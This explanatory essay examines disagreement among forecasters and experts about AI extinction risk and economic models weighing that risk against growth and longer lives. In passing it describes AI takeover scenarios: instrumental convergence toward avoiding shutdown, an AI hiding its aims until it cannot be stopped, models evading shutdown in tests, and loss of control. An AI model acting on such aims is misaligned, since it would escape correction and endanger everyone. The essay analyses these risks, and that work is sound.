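The groups were much closer when the organizers asked about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Asked about the next thousand years, the median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024)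 calls this result one of the most thought-provoking. The thousand-year question covers more outcomes as well as a longer period, so time alone can't account for the convergence.

Still, the expected timing matters a great deal. The concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A skeptic who expects four centuries of gradual change can accept that AI will eventually be very powerful and think there is plenty of time to make it safe.

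### Starting points and the burden of proof

Little of the dispute is about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise found that optimists and pessimists differ mainly over causes and forecasts. The analysis covers only the arguments speakers made in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views.

The skeptics in the 2023 study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived every technology so far. The concerned group started from the observation that humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. These starting points lead to very different probabilities even before anyone considers facts about AI models.

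The choice of starting point also determines who has the burden of proof. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that skeptics can appeal to the historical record, while the concerned have to explain why the future will depart from it. That may be why the concerned relied more on theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He has a point, but the skeptics' starting point is also a choice, and a record of tools and weapons provides little evidence about AI if AI is a new kind of agent.

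### Speed, goals, warnings and institutions

AI has progressed faster than the skeptics expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI then achieved. But some skeptics had arguments that did not depend on slow progress in AI's thinking. They argued that a dangerous AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans.

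People disagree more stubbornly about whether trained systems acquire goals of their own. Those worried about AI risk often appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Both could get their wish if everything were a red cube, but each has a reason to want control of all the resources. This reasoning applies to a system that always acts to maximize some measure of success, but whether training produces such systems is a separate question. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that AI wants "nothing much".

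Severin Field found the same division among specialists in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Their answers fell into two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. As with the summit's attendees, it isn't clear whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Familiarity may not be enough to cause concern, since the skeptics in the 2023 study could explain instrumental convergence and still put the risk near 0.1%.

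People also disagree about whether there will be warning signs before an AI goes wrong. The skeptics expected dangers to show themselves early and developers to fix them by trial and error. If an AI can hide its aims until nobody can stop it, trial and error won't work. People also disagree about what a visible disaster would imply. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would raise their estimate to 37% if AI killed people in two escalating incidents. The median fell to 17%, below where it had started, when participants had about an hour to consider a more carefully specified version of the question. Perhaps participants with more time thought more about how governments would react. Some concerned participants similarly said they would be reassured if testers discovered that models could evade shutdown, because it would mean the testing worked.

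The forecast therefore depends partly on how well institutions will respond. One skeptic wrote that AI experts "understate the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". The concerned answered that competition between companies and between countries rewards haste. They expected more regulation than the skeptics did but doubted that it would be enough. They saw an 80% chance that by 2030 a US law would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the skeptics saw a 10% chance. Neither group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe depended on whether such a law passed.

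### Necessary steps and many routes

Many skeptics argued that extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong. With invented numbers, a skeptic might reason as follows:

- AI far more capable than humans arrives this century: 80%
- it has goals that conflict with human survival: 40%
- developers fail to notice and correct this: 30%
- governments and other institutions fail to contain it: 40%
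- it succeeds in killing everyone: 20%

None of the five steps seems far-fetched, but all of them have to happen, so their combined probability is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%.

Someone else might start from a list of separate ways humanity could lose everything. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk about how to estimate the risk, describes many such scenarios. Suppose the chance is 8% for a takeover by a misaligned AI, 4% for a virus that terrorists design with AI's help, 3% for a war that AI sets off, 7% for a gradual surrender of control that ends in extinction, and 3% for a failure of automated systems that humanity depends on. These add up to 25%. If the routes are independent, that sum double-counts worlds where more than one of them happens, so the exact figure is 1 − (0.92 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.93 × 0.97) ≈ 23%. Each route has less than a 10% chance, but the total is higher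 because humanity has to avoid all five.

Both calculations are valid and, done carefully, would give the same answer. The usual mistake with necessary steps is to forget that each probability must assume the earlier steps have happened. If an AI is far more capable than humans, has hostile goals and has already fooled its developers, the chance that governments fail to contain it may be 80%, not 40%. With 80% at every step, the total is 33%. Forecasters can also push the total down by splitting a step in two and giving each half too low a probability. With many routes, the mistake is to treat them as independent when they share a requirement. If all five routes need AI far more capable than today's, and there is only a 50% chance of that this century, the 23% falls to about 11%.

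Rosenberg and colleagues' survey suggests that the skeptics did not understand one part of this argument. A concerned participant wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival depends on a long series of things going right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left this point out when they listed the concerned group's best arguments. The concerned group readily listed the skeptics' version. So the two sides may have understood each other's individual claims better than how those claims fit together.

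### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a result that makes lasting disagreement look irrational. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, people who reason by the rules of probability must have the same estimates if they have the same priors (the probabilities they give before seeing the evidence) and common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

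The theorem works because another person's estimate is evidence. Suppose Gita and Hal both start at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Gita then learns something that triples the odds, and she moves to 25%. Hal learns something unrelated that divides the odds by three, and he moves to about 3.6%. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. They each combine the two pieces of evidence and return to 10%, without describing what they learned.

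Suppose instead that Gita and Hal have different priors, 25% for Gita and 0.1% for Hal, and both see the same evidence, which is strong enough to multiply the odds by ten. Gita moves to 77% and Hal to 1%. The gap in percentage points has tripled, though neither has made an error. Exchanging estimates won't help, because the gap comes from their priors and not from one knowing something the other doesn't. The two groups in the 2023 study were in much the same position, since one reasoned from the slow pace of history and the other from the fate of less intelligent species.

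The common knowledge condition was not met either, though this is less obvious. Participants in 2023 spent weeks discussing one another's forecasts, but the theorem also requires each person to be certain that the others are rational. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and one skeptic accused the other side of "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" in silos. In the larger 2022 tournament, people did not even know each other's estimates well. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated others' forecasts.

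Even where the theorem doesn't strictly apply, we can still ask why capable people disagree. One commenter on the 2023 study argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it is probably a bad argument. That should worry people who are concerned about AI risk. But the superforecasters' record covers only short-term questions, and by the same logic the superforecasters should give some weight to the opinions of those who have studied AI longest. Yet the median skeptic would not have changed their estimate at all if leading alignment researchers had halved theirs.

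### A mathematician reconsiders

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In a January 2025 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calls his old objections "layer-1 arguments", the ones that come to mind first and have well-known replies. He still doesn't claim to know how large the risk is, but he now thinks that the question deserves serious work and that people who dismiss it should answer those replies.

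Gowers took so long partly because he was avoiding the subject. He feared that if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could not look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He stopped avoiding the subject when Jacob Tsimerman asked him to advise a new institute. Tsimerman had given up mathematical research for AI safety straight after winning a Fields Medal in 2026. Gowers then read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a day, and found it better than he had expected.

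His account fits the case that readers of the 2022 tournament had imagined, in which an intelligent person takes the risk more seriously after first hearing the arguments. The skeptics of 2023 had already heard them. Both cases can be typical, since hearing the arguments may lead people who dismissed the risk to take it seriously, but then do little to settle whether it is 1% or 20%.

### Whether 2026 has narrowed the gap

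Other mathematicians have moved in the same direction. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) contrasts Tao's optimism about AI in 2024 with the questions he was raising by the summer of 2026. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about existential risk. Green (2026) argued in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see, without relying on AI companies, that the speed of development is very worrying.

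The 2023 participants would have drawn a weaker conclusion from the same events. AI has since solved novel mathematical problems, which the concerned group had thought 10% likely by 2030 and the skeptics 20%. As the table shows, neither group considered this important to the risk of catastrophe, and the concerned group's median estimate of that risk was slightly lower if it happened. The mathematicians may be right that the participants underrated it, since watching a machine prove a theorem in one's own field years earlier than expected is different from expecting it to happen someday.

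Other critics have not changed their views. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) and *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) both make the familiar point that such estimates have little evidence behind them, and Lohn recommends tools for handling uncertainty that don't need probabilities. There is also little sign that the concerned have become less worried. Their most informative question was whether three of five alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Two of the five, Nanda and Christiano, spoke publicly in September 2026, and neither sounded reassured.

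So concern has spread, mainly among people who had not studied the question before, but that doesn't show the long-standing opponents have converged. To find out, someone would have to ask both groups the old question again. The answer would also depend on how they measured the gap. If the median skeptic had moved from 0.12% to 1% while the median concerned participant stayed at 20%, the difference would still be 19 percentage points, but the ratio would have fallen from about 170 to 20.

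That move could matter more for policy than it looks. A measure that would halve the risk might be worth adopting only if it lowered the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% would expect a reduction of 0.06 points and should reject the measure. Someone who puts it at 1% would expect a reduction of 0.5 points and should support it, as should someone at 20%. One of the 2023 skeptics had already reached a similar view, writing that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

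## Weighing extinction risk against economic growth

The benefits of taking a risk of extinction partly determine whether a 1% risk calls for the same response as a 25% risk. Economists have tried to weigh the risk against the benefits by choosing the option with the highest expected value.

The usual defense of maximizing expected value is that it gives better results over many decisions. An insurer that does so will make money over thousands of policies, though it loses money on some. This defense is weak for extinction, because there would be no later decisions to make up for the loss. A better one comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Under this theorem, anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximizing the expected value of something, even if they never calculate it.

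The rule of maximizing expected value can't simply be applied to money. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their wealth or took all of it, though in dollars they would break even on average. Economists therefore use utility, a measure of how much a level of consumption is worth to the person who has it. Even then the rule has strange consequences, and Houlden (2024) mentions a notorious one in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. A coin toss between extinction and slightly more than double the world's total welfare always has a positive expected value, so a strict follower of the rule should keep tossing. After ten tosses, humanity would have less than one chance in a thousand of surviving.

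### Growth against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the rule to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that raises the growth of consumption to a rate g and carries a probability d of killing everyone in each year of use. A benevolent planner chooses the number of years, T. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep the new level of consumption for good. If consumption per person starts at c0, it ends at

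c = c0 × e^(gT),

and the chance of surviving to enjoy it is e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the utility of a year lived at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The planner then chooses T to make e^(−dT) × u(c) as large as possible.

One more year of use raises consumption by the fraction g. This adds g × c × u′(c) to yearly utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. It also brings a probability d of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should carry on while the gain is larger than the expected loss, and stop when

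g × c × u′(c) = d × u(c), or u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d.

The fraction on the left, which Jones calls v, is the value of a year of life. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts dollars into years of consumption. So the planner uses the AI until a year of life is worth g/d years of consumption. Population size drops out because the people who would die are the same people who would get richer. The discount rate drops out too, since it scales the gain and the loss equally.

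### What a year of life is worth

To estimate v, Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum a society pays to prevent one expected death. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* explains that this value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

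Jones uses a value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. He puts annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Newer figures give nearly the same ratio, v. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.2 million for 2023, when consumption per person was about $56,000, which makes v about 5.9.

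In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on lives saved by its rules on ozone and fine particles, saying its past valuations had been too uncertain (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). But a regulator that counts a rule's costs in dollars and leaves out the lives it saves is in effect valuing those lives at zero.

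### How fast extra consumption loses its value

The other important input is gamma, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an additional dollar is worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

At a gamma of 1, utility keeps rising with consumption forever, though ever more slowly. At any higher gamma it has a ceiling. If a year at today's average American consumption has a utility of 6 and gamma is 2, no amount of consumption can raise that above 7. With c measured as a multiple of today's average, the value of a year of life is

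- 6 + ln c when gamma is 1
- 7c − 1 when gamma is 2
- 6.5c² − 0.5 when gamma is 3.

If an AI brings 10% growth at a 1% annual risk of extinction, g/d is 10, so the planner uses it until v has risen from 6 to 10. With a gamma of 1, ln c has to reach 4, so consumption must rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a gamma of 2, v reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is only 57% higher.

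| Gamma | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With 10% growth and a 2% annual risk, g/d is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever gamma is. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but they show that a small change in risk can reverse the decision. At this growth rate, the dividing line is an annual risk of about 1.7%.

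Some of the forecasts that alarmed people in September 2026 are low enough that this rule would still allow some use of AI. Hubinger's 10% within ten years is about 1% a year. Someone who accepted a 1% annual risk, expected 10% growth and had a gamma of 2 should, by this rule, want to use AI for about four years. But consumption would have to grow roughly elevenfold every year to justify the risk in Williams's forecast of 70% within three years.

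When gamma is 1, lowering the AI's annual risk also perversely leads the planner to accept a higher total risk of extinction. If the annual risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner uses the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk rises from 33% to 50%.

### A single gamble

It may not be possible to use a dangerous AI for 4.5 years and then put it away. In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI for good or does without it, and adoption brings a one-time chance that everyone dies at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest risk worth taking is

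1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

With a gamma of 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption per person. Growth of 10% raises this value to about 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Unlimited consumption from the first day would raise the value only to 350 and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%, because utility is already close to its ceiling. But if AI brought 10% growth and also halved mortality, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the future would be worth 458 and the highest acceptable risk would be 29%.

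| Gamma | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because an added year of life has a utility of at least 6, while no amount of wealth can add more than 1 to a year that people would have lived anyway. Lower mortality also increases the population in this model, but Jones shows that the result does not depend on that. If the number of births is fixed and nobody discounts the future, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since built a model of AI timing around life expectancy.

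A lower discount rate can either reduce or increase the acceptable extinction risk. When AI brings unlimited consumption and gamma is 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is lost in an extinction. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Two people who both care a great deal about the future could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI risk because they disagree about whether AI will reduce mortality.

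### Which gamma is right

At a gamma of 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also favor them because most estimates from individual behavior are above 1.

Their own model gives a much lower acceptable risk than Jones's when gamma is 2, though not when gamma is 1. With 10% growth and a 1% discount rate, their planner would accept about a 40% risk of immediate extinction if gamma is 1, close to Jones's 35%. If gamma is 2, the limit is about 0.0006%, thousands of times lower than his 4.9%.

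Nearly all of this gap comes from the value of life. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years of consumption and adjusts the utility function to fit. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a gamma of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. People don't behave as if that were true, so Jones's estimate of a few percent is a better guide to what a gamma of 2 implies.

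They also question whether gamma, which both models use, is relevant to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Economists estimate it from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time.

### Who would take the gamble

For any gamma of 1 or more, v rises with consumption. Jones concludes that poorer people, and people with a lower gamma, would accept more risk from AI. Faster growth would give poor people things they badly need, while rich people already have comfortable lives to lose.

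Suppose gamma is 2 and AI would bring everyone 10% growth. For a person who lives on half the average American's consumption, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption, and an annual risk below 4% is worth taking. The limit is 1.7% for the average American and about 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average. At an annual risk of 1%, the richest of the three would want the AI turned off from the first day, the average American would want to keep it running for 4.5 years, and the poorest would want to keep it running for more than 11. They could disagree this way even if they agreed about the facts and were equally fond of life. If gamma is 1, however, the limits are 1.9%, 1.7% and 1.5%, so income hardly matters.

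The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is unreliable at low levels of consumption. By the same formula, a year of life is worth less than half a year's consumption to someone who consumes a fifth of the American average, and an annual extinction risk of 25% is acceptable to them. Jones notes that values below one year's consumption make little sense. The calculation also assumes that AI would raise everyone's consumption at the same rate. Poor people who expected the gains to go to shareholders in other countries would have good reason to refuse the risk.

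At a gamma of 2, the heads of AI companies should be the most cautious people, because most of them are very rich. Growiec and Prettner suspect the opposite, because the careers and public statements of the few people likely to make the decision suggest an unusual tolerance for existential risk. These people may have a low gamma, put the danger well below 1% a year, or expect somebody else to build the technology if they don't.

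### Paying for safety

People who disagree about whether to build AI might still agree on paying to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much reducing the danger is worth. He begins with Covid-19, noting that in 2020 Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so spending to reduce it could be justified in the same way.

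If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending works. This estimate counts only the value that people alive today place on their own lives, not any concern for future generations.

Jones then builds a model in which spending can only partly reduce the risk. In the main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with varying assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was 1% of GDP or more in about 65% of the simulations and zero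 in 33%, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

The larger numbers are hard to reconcile with the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. At $10 million per life, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000, so the main case's spending costs about four times its benefit. This seems to be because the March 2025 version of the model counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

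The simpler argument from the value of life still holds despite this problem, and it can be used to test whether spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile. Ten years of spending at that level would cost about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it reduces the risk by 0.085 percentage points. That is less than a fiftieth of a 5% risk, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It is more than a fifth of the superforecasters' 2022 median estimate, which was 0.38% by 2100. The case for spending 1% of GDP is therefore strong at typical expert estimates, but at the superforecasters' estimate it depends on the spending being very effective.

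People who would accept large risks from AI can still have reason to spend on reducing them. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with a gamma of 1 would accept large risks if there were no alternative, but would also give up about 70% or more of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

### Safety that improves with time

*The A.I. Dilemma* holds the annual risk d constant. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and to apply calculations like his only once no further progress is possible. Leaving out this progress is a large omission, since most proposals to slow AI down are based on the hope that it will happen.

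The first of Houlden's two additions to the simple model was ordinary growth. Jones had compared growth from AI with no growth, but Houlden assumed that consumption would rise by 2% a year even without AI. Under that assumption, stopping gives up less growth, and survivors have a better future to protect. With 10% growth from AI, a 1% annual risk and a gamma just above 1, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15. With a gamma of 2 or 3, the planner would no longer use the AI at all. The 4.5 years of use in Jones's example therefore depend on the assumption that the economy would not grow without AI.

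The second addition was a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth. Houlden assumed that the pause would lower the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare, by up to about 3%, only when gamma was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the other cases, the harm from delaying growth slightly outweighed the benefit of added safety. Surprisingly, only the planners most willing to gamble gained from pausing. They intended to use the AI for decades, so they would benefit from a lower annual risk for longer.

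Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years at low values of gamma and no pause at higher ones. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code. Correcting it produced pauses in some cases where there had been none, so the results with no pause in the original post are not good evidence against pausing.

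All of this depends on how much each month of waiting reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model of one AI company around that unknown. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control. The 75% figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement.

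In Gan's alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same development path. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's wait the company needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to develop at the original pace. The rest can stay on safety research. Under fairly pessimistic assumptions about how productive that research is, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

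By Jones's cutoffs, the full-speed plan's 75% risk would be unacceptable at a gamma of 2 even if AI halved mortality. The slower plan's 8% risk would be acceptable only with that health gain. The comparison is loose because some people might survive a loss of control. But it shows why considering only whether to adopt AI or give it up forever is too narrow. A planner who can get most of the benefits a year or two later, at about a tenth of the risk, has little reason to accept the full-speed plan.

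Extinction risk can also be an argument for faster growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in standard growth models, societies put safety further ahead of growth as they get richer. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, faster growth raises the annual risk but can still lower the total risk, because society sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety. This works only if humanity survives long enough to do that spending, which is doubtful if the danger peaks within the next few years.

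### One planner, and many deaths at once

Jones's planner counts everyone's gains and losses and can turn the AI off at will. AI companies are in a different position. Suppose an AI with a 1% annual risk would raise its owners' consumption by 40% a year and everyone else's by 5%. Everyone else should want it off immediately, since g/d is 5 for them and a year of their lives is worth 6 years of consumption. Owners who started from average consumption would keep it running until a year of life was worth 40 years of consumption. Jones writes in his 2025 paper that the labs' actions have huge effects on other people and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. The assumption that the AI can be turned off at will is just as questionable, since the catastrophe that worries most AI researchers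 is one in which people can no longer turn the system off.

The planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones grants that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the two differ because having children can partly or fully make up for the risk that any one person dies, but nothing makes up for extinction. Others would also count the loss of all future generations.

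Even a modest difference of this kind changes Jones's main result. If extinction is twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the loss from a year of AI use doubles, and 10% growth justifies an annual risk of only about 0.8%. With a gamma of 1, Jones's planner would use an AI with a 1% annual risk for 40 years, but a planner who held this view would never turn it on.

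## Weighing extinction risk against longer lives for people now alive

In Jones's model, a planner accepts far more extinction risk if AI also lengthens lives. Bostrom (2026) bases his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on that possibility. He leaves out economic growth and asks how soon people now alive should want superintelligence if it might let them live for centuries.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which some writers have compared it. A patient with severe coronary disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him anyway. Everyone now alive will also die of something if nobody builds superintelligence, and about 170,000 people die every day. A successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. The patient can wait for a more skillful surgeon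 but may die before the operation.

The comparison to surgery relies on a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. An obvious weakness is that a failed operation kills one patient, who agreed to it, while a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who objected.

Others had noticed earlier that this view favors haste. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists this among Bostrom's arguments. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

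### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and they would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

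(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cutoff would be 33%.

The general formula also allows for better lives. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk m, life expectancy is 1/m, so launching is better when

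x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the cutoff would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case, and from 33% to 67% in the 20-year case.

The model has only two outcomes, long life and immediate death. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, which would make a higher risk tolerable. A reader commenting on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on the forum LessWrong suggested that whoever controls the AI might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If that is worse than death, the tolerable risk should be lower.

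### Choosing when to launch

To Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. He therefore asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research lowers the risk.

Suppose launching AI now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and research removes a tenth of that risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But in Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of the population, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk is 50%, a year's wait lowers it by 5 points, while 1.25% of people die who would have survived an immediate launch, so a longer wait is worthwhile.

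In general, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where r is the continuous rate of safety progress, about 0.105 when research removes 10% of the risk each year. If the risk starts at a higher level p0, the best wait is the time it takes to fall to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/p*).

The table shows the best waits for different starting risks. The paper lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a commenter who reran the model found that this should be 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

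| Share of risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

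Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. When progress is slow, people die during the wait and the survivors gain hardly any safety. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch as soon as the risk is below 69%. When progress is fast, it is worth waiting for a much lower risk, but the wait is short. If research removes 90% each year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 1%, which takes less than two years from a starting risk of 50%. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate.

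The short waits depend heavily on a simplification. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of death each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The real rate is lower because most people alive today are unlikely to die for decades. With 0.8% in the formula and 10% yearly progress, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 19%. The right threshold is somewhat higher, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, the best wait from a 20% risk would be several years, not eight months. The 97% cutoff is unaffected because it depends only on average life expectancy.

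### Discounting and the value of extra years

The 97% cutoff depends on people valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one next year. If they discount the future at 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, so the cutoff for launching now rather than never falls to 44%. Discounting also lengthens most of the waits in the table.

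The prospect of better lives after an AI launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Waiting improves the chance of ever reaching those lives, so the better they would be, the more reason there also is to be careful. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting favors an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better years sooner.

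Bostrom also allows for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. He raises a person's total years, after discounting and adjusting for quality, to the power of 0.74, a value based on estimates from health economics. Doubling the total then makes it worth only 1.67 times as much. Someone with these preferences would still be willing to take considerable risks. Leaving discounting aside, if they had 40 years left, they would accept a coin toss between immediate death and 103 more years, which many people would surely refuse.

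The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, with research removing 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | none | 6.7 years |
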